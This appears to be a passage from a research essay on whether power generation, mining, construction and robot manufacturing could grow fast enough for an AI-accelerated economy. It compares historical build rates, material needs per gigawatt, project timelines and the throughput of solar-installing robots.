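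Solar has also broken Kramer and Haigh's rule. Electricity provides about 19% of the energy that people and businesses use, so solar passed 1% of that total around 2023. Its annual additions then nearly doubled in two years instead of leveling off. The IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources* reports that solar provided more than a quarter of the growth in world energy supply in 2025, ahead of natural gas at 17%.

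Wind has followed the rule much more closely. It generates about as much electricity as solar, but its output rose by 205 TWh in 2025, less than the record 265 TWh in 2021, according to Carbon Brief's *Clean energy pushes fossil-fuel power into reverse for ‘first time ever’*. The contrast suggests that the rule describes only some technologies. Solar may have been an exception for longer because its panels are small and identical.

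Solar growth may now be slowing as well. Solar supplied just over 10% of the world's electricity in the first half of 2026, up from 8.9% a year earlier (pv magazine's *Battery boom brings round-the-clock solar closer, Ember says* (2026)). If total generation grew by about 3%, solar output grew by 15% to 20%, compared with 30% in 2025. This is probably partly because installations slumped in China.

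This slowdown could be the start of a plateau or a gap between two pulses of growth. Even at the slower pace, solar's share of the world's electricity grows by about 1.2 percentage points a year and would reach nearly 15% in 2030. That is near the upper end of the middle range in the forecast by Jakhmola and colleagues, so their median looks a little low.

### Scenario needs divided by the records

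The next table compares what the scenarios need with how much the same power system, American or worldwide, grew in 2025. It also compares those needs with growth of 11.7% a year, the pace of China after 2002 and of the United States during the war. The table assumes that data centers use 70% of their capacity on average. The two 2030 rows spread the growth evenly from 30 GW at the start of 2026.

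| Scenario | Average GW added in a year | Ratio to growth in 2025 | Ratio to 11.7% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| World AI data centers, 100 GW by 2030 (EPRI) | 10 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| World AI data centers, 327 GW by 2030 (RAND) | 42 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| American AI data centers in 2027 (AI 2027) | 19 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| World economy doubling in 5 years | 540 | 5.6 | 1.3 |
| World economy doubling in 1 year | 3,630 | 37 | 8.5 |
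| World economy doubling in 8 months | about 6,600 | 68 | 16 |

The data center scenarios fit within the records. Even RAND's path needs less than half of the world's recent growth on average, although its last year would need about as much as all of the world's growth in 2025. Other customers also want more electricity, so meeting both demands would strain supply. Only the scenario for American data centers in 2027 exceeds recent growth, and it would still require a much smaller percentage increase than the United States achieved in the 1950s.

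If the world economy doubled in five years, power generation would have to grow at about the limit of historical build rates. The world would need to add 540 average gigawatts in the first year, which is 15% of its electricity supply. Every country would have to match France's best year of reactor connections, relative to its own supply, and then repeat that percentage increase every year on a growing base.

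Doubling in one year is far faster than anything in the records. Solar plants alone would need about 33,000 GW of panels in the first year, 33 times what the world's existing factories can make in a year. The industry's deliveries grew by 93% in 2023, its best recent year, and at that rate would take a little over five years to reach 33,000 GW. The last two rows also assume that the whole economy, not just a small robot sector, doubles at once and that energy use rises in proportion.

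### Should past growth count as a bound?

Those who treat historical build rates as a bound point out that many different obstacles have slowed energy technologies. Reactors became more expensive, American power lines met local opposition, and Chinese solar farms drove down the price of their own midday output. Chalmers University of Technology's *Expansion of wind and solar power too slow to stop climate change* quotes Cherp as saying that wind and solar may have "natural limits" to their speed. A builder who removes one obstacle may run into another that the model left out. Historical growth rates already include the effects of all these obstacles, even those nobody understands.

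Confident predictions of rapid change also have a poor record. Scientific American's *A Global Transition to Renewable Energy Will Take Many Decades* recalls that in 1976 Amory Lovins envisaged small renewable sources supplying a third of America's energy by 2000. They fell far short. By contrast, Carbon Commentary's *The time needed for Energy Transitions* (2016) argued that the forces that slowed earlier fuels would not slow solar, which has been right so far. Experts have been wrong in both directions, which supports wide error bars more than a firm ceiling.

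The main objection to using these records as a bound is that they often reflect demand rather than how fast plants could be built. French reactor builders, Chinese boiler makers and solar panel factories all had spare capacity when their booms ended. Weak demand can also explain a low peak, because a new source has to displace existing plants where demand is flat. Solar growth in Japan peaked at about 1.1% of supply a year in a market with little growth, while in China it reached 3.2% with demand rising by 5%. Two countries prove little, but the difference is consistent with the objection. In a fast-growing AI economy, demand would not be the constraint.

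The other objection is about labor. Human engineers, welders and electricians built everything in the first table, and a country can't double its number of skilled workers in a year. If machines could do that work, one of the limits behind every record would loosen. But every boom in the records had that limit, so we can't tell from them how much faster construction would have gone without it.

Past growth is therefore a good guide to how fast power for data centers can grow before 2030, since it will depend on the same kinds of factories, crews and permit offices. It is a much weaker guide to an economy where machines build more machines. The peak rates show what people achieved during booms, but most booms ended too early to show what would have limited them next. Even with enough customers and unlimited labor, builders would still need steel, copper, silicon and time for concrete to harden.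 A doubling time of one year would require material supplies and construction to keep pace across the whole economy, which even the wartime aircraft industry did not have to achieve.

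## Materials needed per gigawatt and how fast mining has grown

Building 1,000 average gigawatts of solar power with batteries in one year would take about twice as much copper and nearly three times as much silver as the world mines in a year. It would also take six times as much purified silicon as existing plants can make in a year. The silicon shortage would be the easiest to fix, because factories can make silicon from common quartz. Copper has to come from mines, which can take more than a decade to open.

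### What power plants are made of

The first table gives typical amounts for each gigawatt of nameplate capacity, in tonnes. Solar capacity is in DC.

| Plant | Steel | Concrete | Copper | Aluminum | Silicon | Silver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 65,000 | 60,000 | 4,500 | 7,500 | 2,000 | 8.3 |
| Onshore wind | 130,000 | 400,000 | 2,900 | 1,000 | – | – |
| Nuclear | 50,000 | 400,000 | 1,500 | 200 | – | – |
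| Gas (combined-cycle) | 30,000 | 100,000 | 1,100 | 200 | – | – |
| Coal | 50,000 | 160,000 | 1,200 | 400 | – | – |

Dividing the tonnes per gigawatt of capacity by the capacity factor gives the tonnes per gigawatt of average output. The second table uses capacity factors of 11% for solar, 22% for wind and 79% for nuclear, as in earlier comparisons, and assumed values of 60% for gas and 50% for coal.

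| Plant | Steel | Concrete | Copper | Aluminum | Silicon | Silver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 590,000 | 550,000 | 41,000 | 68,000 | 18,000 | 75 |
| Onshore wind | 590,000 | 1,800,000 | 13,000 | 4,500 | – | – |
| Nuclear | 63,000 | 510,000 | 1,900 | 250 | – | – |
| Gas (combined-cycle) | 50,000 | 170,000 | 1,800 | 300 | – | – |
| Coal | 100,000 | 320,000 | 2,400 | 800 | – | – |

These are rough figures. The steel figure for wind is the sum of the parts listed in OpenEI's *Wind Overview*, which describes a US Department of Energy database, and could be anywhere from 75,000 to 180,000 tonnes per gigawatt. The steel and concrete figures for gas and coal come from American plant inventories made around 2000. The solar figures are probably too high for a new farm because designs have become lighter. The Breakthrough Institute's *Updated Mining Footprints and Raw Material Needs for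 Clean Energy* puts utility-scale solar at 1.8 tons of material per gigawatt-hour over its lifetime, compared with 7.1 for onshore wind and 0.6 to 1.4 for nuclear.

The best recent source on solar's copper use is *Primary and Secondary Material Flows for the Future Global Deployment* (Abdelbaky, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a forecast to 2050. Its totals imply roughly 3,500 to 5,500 tonnes of copper per gigawatt, three quarters of it in cables. Its aluminum figure is about twice the table's because the forecast assumes aluminum mounting structures, whereas many large solar farms use steel.

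Per gigawatt of average output, solar needs about 20 times as much copper as nuclear power and nine times as much steel. A sunny desert site with a capacity factor of 22% would halve the amounts solar needs, though it might require long power lines, which also contain a lot of metal.

Coal plants take little material to build but need fuel. Our World in Data's *Low-carbon technologies need far less mining than fossil fuels* (2024) calculates that coal power requires 26 times as much mining as solar power for the same electricity, counting waste rock. That comparison spreads a solar farm's materials over its whole life, but in a rapid build-out, miners have to dig up all of them before the farm produces anything. By the figures in Our World in Data's *Mining requirements of different electricity sources*, coal power requires about 10 million tonnes of coal and rock a year for each gigawatt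 of average output. A solar farm with the same average output and a 25-year life also requires about 10 million tonnes in total, so in its first year it needs roughly as much mining as coal power does.

### Using less silver and silicon

Solar manufacturers have cut their silicon use from about 16 grams per watt in 2004 to about 2 grams now by slicing thinner wafers, wasting less silicon and making more efficient cells.

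Silver carries current from the front and back of each solar cell. Manufacturers used about 82 million ounces in 2020 and 186.6 million in 2025, according to *Solar silver thrifting not enough to curb demand*. Solar installations grew much faster, from 146 to 698 GW, so silver use per watt fell from about 17 to 8 milligrams. *Circularity in Perovskite-Based Tandem Photovoltaics for Terawatt-Scale Deployment* (Sekkat, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives a higher figure, about 12 milligrams per watt, for TOPCon, the most common type of cell.

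The Silver Institute, an industry body, expects solar's silver use to fall by another 19% in 2026. Crux Investor attributes the drop to manufacturers using less silver in each cell, but weaker solar demand probably explains much of it.

### The fastest decades for each material

The next table shows the fastest or nearly the fastest ten-year growth in world output of each material since 1950, based on rounded figures from the US Geological Survey and industry statistics.

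| Material | Period | Output at start and end | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polysilicon | 2005–2015 | 0.03 to 0.34 million tonnes | 27% |
| Lithium | 2014–2024 | 0.035 to 0.24 million tonnes | 21% |
| Aluminum | 1950–1960 | 1.5 to 4.5 million tonnes | 12% |
| Cement | 2003–2013 | 2,000 to 4,100 million tonnes | 7% |
| Steel | 2001–2011 | 850 to 1,540 million tonnes | 6% |
| Copper, mined | 1950–1960 | 2.4 to 3.9 million tonnes | 5% |
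| Silver, mined | 1980–1990 | 0.011 to 0.017 million tonnes | 4.5% |

China accounted for about 80% of the growth in steel and three quarters of the growth in cement. Its steel output rose by roughly 17% a year. As with electricity, a large country's output can grow much faster than the world's for a while.

Polysilicon, aluminum and cement come from quartz, bauxite and limestone, which are abundant. To increase output, producers mainly need more factories and energy, and they can copy a working plant at a new site. Copper miners have to find an unusually rich deposit, design a mine around it and bring in roads, water and power. As they use up the best ore, they also have to dig more rock for each tonne of metal.

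Silver production is even harder to expand because most silver is a by-product of mining lead, zinc, copper and gold, and miners won't open a copper mine just to get the silver. The world produced 846.6 million ounces in 2025, slightly less than in 2015, although the price had risen more than fourfold. The Silver Institute's *Silver Market in a Deficit for Fifth Straight Year* (2026) reports that demand has exceeded supply every year since 2021.

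Lithium shows that mining can also grow quickly. Output rose 31.3% in 2023, according to Latitude Media's *Clean tech mining is getting less extractive as efficiency improves*. But lithium output started from a very small base, and copper output is about 100 times larger by weight. Miners also already knew of large lithium deposits that nobody had needed before electric cars.

### How long a mine takes

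The Energy Transitions Commission's *Material and Resource Requirements for the Energy Transition* (2023) says that a large new copper mine can take up to 20 years to open and a lithium mine four to seven. Major mines that opened in the 2010s averaged about 16 years from discovery to first production. Companies spent most of that time exploring, studying whether the mine would be profitable, and getting permits and financing. Planning and building the mine took four or five years.

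Expanding an existing mine usually takes two to five years, because the company already knows the deposit and has roads and power. The Kamoa-Kakula copper mine in the Democratic Republic of the Congo opened and expanded unusually fast. Drillers found the rich Kakula deposit in 2016, the mine opened in 2021, and the company added a second processing plant in 2022 and a third in 2024. So a major copper mine can open within about five years of a discovery, at least when the ore is very rich and the government is supportive.

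Mines have less idle capacity than American power plants had before the Second World War. American mines already run at about 85% of capacity, so running them harder would add little output. Meeting a sudden increase in demand would mostly have to wait for new or larger mines.

### Materials for 1,000 average gigawatts

If the world economy doubled in five years, it would need 540 average gigawatts of extra electricity in the first year, and if it doubled in one year, 3,630. Consider 1,000 average gigawatts, all from solar. At a capacity factor of 11%, that takes

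$$\frac{1{,}000\ \text{GW}}{0.11} \approx 9{,}100\ \text{GW}$$

of panels. Batteries that can supply 1,000 GW for 12 hours must hold 12,000 GWh. Today's common lithium iron phosphate batteries contain about 100 tonnes of lithium, 600 tonnes of copper and 800 tonnes of aluminum per gigawatt-hour.

The last column assumes that other users keep using the same amount as now, and that output grows at the record rate in the previous table until it can meet both needs.

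| Material | Needed in the year | Share of present world output | Years of record growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polysilicon | 18 million tonnes | 600% (of capacity) | 8 |
| Lithium | 1.2 million tonnes | 500% | 9 |
| Silver | 75,000 tonnes | 290% | 31 |
| Copper | 48 million tonnes | 210% | 23 |
| Aluminum | 78 million tonnes | 105% | 7 |
| Steel | 590 million tonnes | 32% | 5 |
| Cement | 80 million tonnes | 2% | Less than 1 |

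Polysilicon would run short first, since existing plants could supply only about a sixth of what is needed. But at past growth rates, polysilicon production would reach the required level in eight years, while copper would take 23 and silver 31. Silver is easier to replace, so copper looks like the more serious limit. Abdelbaky and colleagues also identify copper as potentially the biggest bottleneck for solar, although solar grows far more slowly in their scenarios. It uses 7 to 15 million tonnes of copper a year in the mid-2040s, or 30% to 65% of what the world mines now. They cite forecasts of a copper shortfall of about 11 million tonnes a year by 2035.

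The example leaves out new power lines, factories and robots, which would also need steel and copper. It also doesn't account for long cloudy periods, when 12 hours of storage wouldn't be enough.

### Metal in the ground and metal per year

The 48 million tonnes of copper in the example is more than two years of mining but 5% of known reserves. Reserves are the deposits that companies can mine profitably today. Resources also include known deposits that are too low-grade or remote to mine now, and sometimes estimates of undiscovered ones. Reserves and resources limit how much the world can build in total, while yearly mine output limits how fast the world can build it.

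Mineral reserves are large enough for ordinary energy scenarios. *Future Demand for Electricity Generation Materials Under Different Climate Mitigation Scenarios* (Wang, Hausfather and colleagues, 2023) estimated the need for 15 materials in 75 climate scenarios to 2050 and found that reserves would suffice in all of them, but that output of some materials would have to grow a great deal. Sustainability by Numbers' *The world has enough minerals for low-carbon electricity* likewise argues that opening mines in time is a bigger problem than running out of minerals.

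Would the stocks also be enough for a much larger economy? With today's solar farms, 18 terawatts (TW) of average power, close to the world's total energy use, would take about 740 million tonnes of copper, three quarters of reserves. But engineers could design for much lower material use. Suppose panels were thin plastic films with perovskite cells (a newer kind that needs very little material) and lasted only a year. Suppose also that batteries stored energy in iron, and that lines carried the power 1,000 km. The table gives the material needed at three levels of average power, in millions of tonnes:

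| Element | 18 TW | 100 TW | 1,000 TW | Reserves | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 495 | 2,751 | 27,512 | 87,000 | At least 260,000 |
| Carbon | 67 | 374 | 3,741 | 1,000,000 | At least 7,500,000 |
| Copper | 15.9 | 88.4 | 884 | 980 | 1,500 |
| Nickel | 4.7 | 25.9 | 259 | 140 | At least 350 |
| Iodine | 1.6 | 9.1 | 90.8 | 6.3 | At least 90,000 |
| Lead | 1.1 | 6.1 | 60.6 | 95 | At least 2,000 |
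| Zinc | 0.38 | 2.1 | 21.0 | 240 | 1,900 |
| Tin | 0.22 | 1.2 | 12.4 | 6.0 | – |
| Cesium | 0.06 | 0.31 | 3.1 | At most 0.19 | – |

At 100 TW, demand for iodine and cesium, both ingredients of the perovskite, would exceed reserves. Seawater contains plenty of iodine, and other perovskite recipes need no cesium. Demand for tin and nickel would exceed reserves before 1,000 TW, and demand for copper would come close. The copper limit may be higher than reserves suggest, since the Energy Transitions Commission puts copper resources at 5,600 million tonnes.

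Nobody has built such a system, and the design uses about 46 times less copper per average gigawatt than today's solar farms. The table covers only one build. If the panels, cables and batteries lasted just one year, keeping 18 TW running without recycling would take another 16 million tonnes of copper every year, about 70% of what the world now mines.

### Poorer ore

As an economy grows, its mines have to use poorer ore. Halving the share of metal in the ore, *g*, means digging and crushing twice as much rock, so to a first approximation

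$$\text{mining equipment per tonne of metal} \propto \frac{1}{g}$$

Copper ore now averages about 0.5% copper. Nearly all the copper ever mined, around 800 million tonnes, is still in use in buildings, machines and wires. Doubling the world's physical capital with the same designs would therefore mean mining about as much again. The estimates below show what this would do:

| Size of the economy | Copper in the marginal ore | Equipment per tonne of copper | Equipment per tonne of nickel |
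|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.5% | 1 | 1 |
| 2 times | 0.37% | 1.4 times | 1.5 times |
| 5 times | 0.25% | 2 times | 2.5 times |
| 10 times | 0.15% | 3.3 times | Under 4 times |

Iron would need at most 1.4 times as much equipment even in an economy ten times larger, and aluminum is one of the most common elements in the Earth's crust. But in rock with less than about 0.1% copper, the copper mostly doesn't form separate grains that a mill can sort out. Extracting it would mean dissolving the rock itself, which could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

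The simple formula may overestimate how much energy use rises when ore grades fall modestly. At a group of copper mines, the average grade fell by 25% over ten years, which by the formula should have raised energy use per tonne by a third. Total energy use rose by 46%, but output also rose by 30%, so energy use per tonne increased by only about 12%. Better equipment probably explains some of the difference, and smelting takes about the same energy per tonne whatever the ore's grade.

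Mining is only about 4% of the activity that goes into making new capital, so even doubling its equipment needs would hardly slow an economy that already had enough mines. Today's economy would first have to open many new mines, which is the harder problem.

### Replacing scarce metals

Aluminum can replace copper in most cables. It conducts 61% as well as copper, so an aluminum cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-sectional area to carry the same current. The cable is nearly 1.3 times as thick but weighs half as much. In the example of 1,000 average gigawatts, switching all the solar cables to aluminum would replace 31 million tonnes of copper with about 15 million tonnes of aluminum. The project would still need 17 million tonnes of copper, or 75% of present output, and the years of record growth required would fall from 23 to about 11.

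Replacing copper with aluminum has drawbacks. Aluminum cables need careful joints, because the metal forms an oxide layer that conducts poorly, and the thicker wires make motors and transformers bulkier. Smelting the extra aluminum would take about 230 TWh of electricity. Sodium-ion batteries could save additional copper, because they can use aluminum foil instead, and they contain no lithium. The Energy Transitions Commission expects them to have only a small share of the market at first.

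Copper can replace silver in solar cells, but Kitco's *Silver's solar paradox* (2026) reports that copper has unsolved reliability problems and that TOPCon cells, the most common type, are hard to adapt. Manufacturers bake the contacts into these cells at temperatures high enough for copper to spread into the silicon and ruin it. But Aiko, a Chinese manufacturer, already sells a different type of cell that contains no silver.

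Xu, Isabella and Vogt (2024), in *Future material demand for global silicon-based PV modules under net-zero emissions target*, found that solar could need anywhere from 144,000 to 1,121,000 tonnes of silver in total from 2022 to 2050, depending on the type of cell. The types that use the most silver also tend to use indium, and Abdelbaky and colleagues conclude that manufacturers will have to replace the indium to build a terawatt or more each year.

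### Why recycling helps little during fast growth

Recycling can supply only as much metal as old equipment contains. If installations grow by a fraction *g* each year and panels last *L* years, then even perfect recycling can supply at most

$$\text{recycled share} = \frac{1}{(1+g)^L}$$

of the material for new ones. With panels that last 25 years, the share is 9% if installations grow by 10% a year and 3% if they double every five years. If they double every year, it is practically zero. Panels that lasted only one year would be very different, because even with annual doubling, last year's panels could supply half the material for this year's.

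For more ordinary growth, Abdelbaky and colleagues estimate that perfect recycling could cover 15% to 20% of solar's material needs from 2025 to 2050. The share for silver is higher, at 30% to 45%, because old panels contain more silver than new ones need. But Sekkat and colleagues report that recyclers recover only 15% to 20% of the silicon and silver in discarded panels, partly because manufacturers seal the layers together so that panels survive decades outdoors. The technology is improving, and pv magazine's *PV module recycling technologies progressing, says IEA PVPS* (2026) describes a commercial process that recovers 98% of the silicon. However, recovered silicon is often too impure for new cells, and in a fast build-out there would be few old panels to recycle.

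## Which construction steps automated labor could shorten

Even with enough steel, copper and silicon, a country still has to design, build and test its power plants. If crews on site worked ten times as fast, they could finish a large solar farm in less than half the usual time. A reactor might take only a third less time, because its builders would still have to wait for the steel vessel, let the concrete harden and start the plant in stages.

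### Building a solar farm, a gas plant and a reactor

The table gives rough figures for large plants, excluding permits and the time orders spend in a queue. Many steps overlap, so the rows can add up to more than the total. Commissioning means testing a finished plant and bringing it into service.

| Step | Solar farm | Combined-cycle gas plant | Reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed design | 2–6 months | 6–12 months | Years if new, months if repeated |
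| Making the main components | Weeks for panels, 3 months for a large transformer | About a year | About 3 years |
| Site work and foundations | 2–4 months | 6–9 months | 1–2 years |
| Structures and installation | 4–8 months | 12–15 months | 3–4 years |
| Waiting for concrete to cure | Almost none | Weeks | Several months in total |
| Testing and commissioning | 1–3 months | 4–6 months | 1 year or more |
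| Whole project | 6–18 months | 2–3 years | 6–7 years in China, with site preparation |
| Site labor's share of cost | About 10% | 20–30% | 30–40%, more with engineers and supervisors |

The fastest projects have taken much less time. The Indian company Adani built the 648 MW Kamuthi solar plant in eight months with around 8,500 workers, finishing in 2016. Siemens and two Egyptian partners completed three gas plants totaling 14.4 GW in 27.5 months. Japan connected the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 reactor to the grid in 1996, a little over three years after pouring the first concrete.

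Australian targets for robots give a check on solar's labor share. ARENA's *Luminous Robotics Scale for a Solar Future Deployment*, from the country's renewable energy agency, describes a trial that aims to make installation 3.5 times as efficient and cut the lifetime cost of solar electricity by up to 6.2%. If the whole saving came from installation labor, that labor would account for

$$\frac{6.2\%}{1 - 1/3.5} \approx 8.7\%$$

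of the cost. Even free installation would then make solar power only about 9% cheaper.

### Labor, planning and physics

More workers or faster machines can shorten jobs such as clearing land, driving piles, bolting down panels, welding pipes and pulling cables. Longer working hours can too. Machines running around the clock would work 168 hours a week, about 3.4 times as many as a site that now works 50.

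Space limits how much adding workers can speed up construction. Many crews can work on a solar farm at once, but inside a reactor building, electricians may have to wait until the pipefitters leave the room. The Kamuthi solar farm had about 13 workers per megawatt, while the 440 MW Culcairn solar farm in Australia had 600 workers, or fewer than 1.5 per megawatt.

Better planning can save time without robots. Eash-Gates and colleagues cite evidence that workers on American nuclear sites were unproductive for about three quarters of their scheduled hours, mostly because they were waiting for materials, tools or other crews. If AI scheduling eliminated half of that idle time, the same workers would do two and a half times as much work. Custom engineering and rework also waste time, which helps explain why French builders did best when they repeated a design.

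SemiAnalysis' *The Wild Wild West of Lego Datacenters* estimates that designing data centers around prefabricated modules shortens construction by about 36%, or seven to nine months, and lowers the cost per megawatt by about 8%. Much of the work moves to a factory, where it can continue while other crews prepare the site.

Delays before construction may be harder to remove. *Shovel Ready Projects and Commercial Construction Activity's Long and Variable Lags* (Glancy, Kurtzman and Loewenstein, 2025) found that American developers abandon nearly half of the commercial buildings they start planning. AI could draw up the plans faster, but some of these projects presumably fail because the owner loses interest or the money runs out.

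Physics sets the pace of some other steps. Engineers usually design for the strength that concrete reaches after 28 days, although builders can often start on the next section within a few days. Large steel forgings need time to heat and cool evenly. The time heat takes to travel a distance *L* through a solid is roughly

$$t \approx \frac{L^2}{\alpha}$$

where *α* measures how quickly heat spreads through the material. For hot steel it is about 8 × 10⁻⁶ square meters per second, so heat takes nearly five days to reach the center of an ingot with a radius of 1.8 meters. Doubling the radius would quadruple the time. A forge heats such an ingot several times, which adds up to weeks. But a reactor vessel takes about three years to make, so most of that time goes to forging, machining, welding and inspection, or to waiting between them.

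Reactor tests also have minimum times. Before loading fuel, engineers raise the cooling system well above its working pressure to look for leaks, then run it hot for weeks. After loading fuel, they increase the power in stages and check the plant at each stage. Georgia's Vogtle 3 took nine months from fuel loading to commercial operation, while China's Fuqing 5 took less than five. The difference suggests that much of the time in a typical start-up goes to repairs and procedures, which better construction or planning could reduce.

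*Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* is more pessimistic. It considers an AI that can do all the engineering and planning but has no humanoid robots. An EUV lithography machine takes four or five months to assemble, or seven to nine including setup in the chip factory, and the essay argues that better planning can't eliminate precise assembly, calibration and testing. That seems right for an AI without robots, but robots could do some of the assembly, and more or faster robots could shorten it.

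### When some steps become ten times faster

If a share *p* of a project's time becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, a project that took *T* will take

$$T' = T\left(1 - p + \frac{p}{s}\right)$$

Consider a solar farm that takes 52 weeks, counting only the time that each step adds to the schedule. The durations are illustrative.

| Step | Now | Panel work 10 times faster | All site work 10 times faster | Design 10 times faster too |
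|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design and ordering | 10 weeks | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearing, roads and piles | 12 weeks | 12 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Frames and panels | 14 weeks | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Cables and substation | 8 weeks | 8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Testing and commissioning | 8 weeks | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 52 weeks | 39.4 | 21.4 | 12.4 |

Robots that speed up only the work on the frames and panels shorten the project by 24%. Speeding up all the site work shortens it by 59%. Even if site work took no time, design and testing would still take 18 weeks.

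The time needed to make the reactor vessel also limits how much time faster site work can save. Suppose the vessel takes 36 months to make and the builder orders it when site preparation begins. In a normal project, it arrives six months before the building is ready for it. If site work becomes ten times faster, the building is ready in less than ten months, and the crew has to wait more than two years for the vessel.

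| Step | Now | Site work 10 times faster | Same, with a vessel in stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site preparation | 12 months | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Building the structures | 24 months | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Waiting for concrete | 6 months | 6 | 6 |
| Waiting for the vessel | 0 | 26.4 | 0 |
| Installing equipment | 22 months | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Tests before loading fuel | 8 months | 8 | 8 |
| Loading fuel and staged start-up | 6 months | 6 | 6 |
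| Total | 78 months | 52.2 | 25.8 |

A builder that orders a long series of identical reactors can have vessels made in advance, as France did. Doing site work ten times as fast would then make the whole project three times as fast. Builders could also run some tests while work continues elsewhere in the plant, so the total times are probably a little high.

### Robots on solar farms

Several companies now use robots for part of the work of installing solar panels. The robots pick up a panel, use cameras to find its place on the frame, and set it down. Create Digital's *Rise of the robots solar panels* describes LUMI, a robot from the start-up Luminous. People still unbox the panels for LUMI, then fasten them and tighten the bolts.

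Here is how the companies' figures compare with a manual crew's:

| Crew or robot | Panels per shift | People | Panels per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual crew | 600–700 | 6 | 100–117 |
| Rosendin, Texas | 350–400 | 2 | 175–200 |
| Maximo, California | 400–500 per robot | 2 or 3 per robot | Up to about 190 |
| Leapting, Australia | 480 at full speed, about 200 on average | – | – |

Robots like these roughly double each worker's output. But a single robot places fewer panels per shift than six people do, so a developer that wants to finish sooner needs several robots.

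Robots can install solar panels much more slowly in the field than claimed. CleanTechnica's *Meet the Robot Replacing Four Workers at a Time on Solar Projects* (2025) gives the speed of a robot from the Chinese company Leapting as 60 panels an hour, or 480 in an eight-hour day. But at Culcairn, where it worked from February 2025, the robot placed almost 10,000 panels in just under ten weeks, or about 200 per working day, according to pv magazine's *Leapting robot completes install of 10,000 PV modules* (2025).

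CleanTechnica also compares the robot with a crew of four that places 100 to 120 panels a day, but this seems to mistake one worker's output for the whole crew's. Leapting gives 90 to 120 a day for one worker in pv magazine's *Mounting install at Culcairn Solar Farm picks up pace using Leapting robots* (2025), and the manual crew in the table works at about the same rate per person. At full speed, then, the robot replaces four or five people.

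RenewEconomy's *Chinese robot does job of three to four humans* reports Leapting's claim that the robot helped cut project delivery time by 25%. That can't be true of the whole Culcairn solar farm, because the robot placed only about 1.5% of its more than 600,000 panels.

Maximo, a panel-installing robot developed by the American power company AES, has the best record so far. When it had installed nearly 10 MW, AES said the robot could install panels in half the time at half the cost, and planned to use it on up to 5 GW of projects over three years. In March 2026, Maximo robots finished installing 100 MW at Bellefield, a 1 GW solar farm in California, where the fleet had grown from one to four. PV Tech's *You're going to see a lot more of these* (2026) reports the company's figure of up to 24 panels per person per hour, nearly double the usual rate in the region.

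The 100 MW is a substantial result, but the productivity figures come from the company. Progress was also slower than planned. Oitzman, an editor at The Robot Report, wrote that Maximo was building about 15% of Bellefield's second phase and expected to finish that part in December.

Luminous tested its robots at Culcairn and at Goorambat East, a 250 MW Australian solar farm. Luminous's chief executive said the robots beat their target rate, according to pv magazine's *Autonomous robot module installation trial fast tracks Victorian solar farm* (2025). The company has promised to publish its data, which would let others check the claim. Goorambat East also shows how long commissioning can take. PV Tech's *AI-powered robot installers exceed targets at Engie's 250MW solar project in Australia* reports that the farm was due to deliver its first power in October 2025 but not to reach full output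 until mid-2026.

Terabase, an American company, uses machines to assemble solar panels and frames in a temporary factory on the site, then carries the finished sections into the field. Its first commercial job, in 2023, was 17 MW of a 225 MW Arizona project. Built Robotics makes machines that drive the steel piles under solar panels, and TaiyangNews' *Luminous Wins AUD 4.9M In ARENA's Solar ScaleUp Challenge* reports that the company received A$1.3 million from ARENA.

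Automation is further along in earthmoving, at least in mines. Rio Tinto has run driverless trucks in Western Australia since 2008 and estimated that each worked about 700 hours more in 2017 than a truck with a driver, at around 15% lower cost. Mines suit automation because trucks repeat the same routes and the company controls who enters, whereas construction sites change every day. In late 2025 the start-up Bedrock Robotics said its autonomous excavators had moved about 65,000 cubic yards of earth and rock at an American factory site, with people supervising.

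A huge solar build-out wouldn't need many robots to install the panels. Maximo's robots each place about 450 panels, or 0.25 MW, per shift. Working three shifts a day for 350 days, one robot could install about 260 MW a year. Doubling the world's electricity supply in a year would require 33,000 GW of solar, which would take around 125,000 robots to install, plus machines for the piles, frames and cables.

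### How fast robot production could grow

Factories worldwide already make about 570,000 robotic arms a year, more than four times that number. General-purpose robots that could do most construction jobs are much scarcer. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, estimates how quickly factories could make more of them if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work.

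They start from current trends:

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The growth of humanoid robot output is a weak guide to future growth, because output started near zero and most buyers want the robots for research or publicity. Robot arm output grows slowly because the market is mature, so its growth rate is little evidence of how fast factories could make arms if demand surged.

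Denain and Rivière then look at earlier surges in demand. American fighter plane output grew 1.25-fold a year before the United States entered the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year afterward, so the yearly multiplier rose by a factor of about 2.2. In the most comparable cases, the factor was 1.4 to 2.2. Applying this range to robots gives doubling times of 5 to 8 months for four-legged robots and 10 to 16 months for arms, drones and wheeled robots. These estimates depend on only a few cases, most of them from wartime.

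A new factory takes 6 to 9 months to build in China if money is no object, and at least two years in most Western countries, although converting a car plant can take 6 to 10 months. Making 10 million humanoid robots a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, built by around 40,000 workers. Until the first of these factories opened, robot output couldn't grow much faster than it does now.

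Most parts are plentiful, but precision reducers are not. These gearboxes turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and a humanoid needs six, so

$$\frac{3\ \text{million}}{6} = 500{,}000$$

humanoids a year is the most that today's output could support, even if no other industry bought any. Another type of reducer gives the same limit. Robots with more dexterous hands could need three times as many reducers. But factories can expand, since reducers require accuracy in micrometers and no clean rooms. Denain and Rivière think output could rise 10- to 30-fold in a demand surge.

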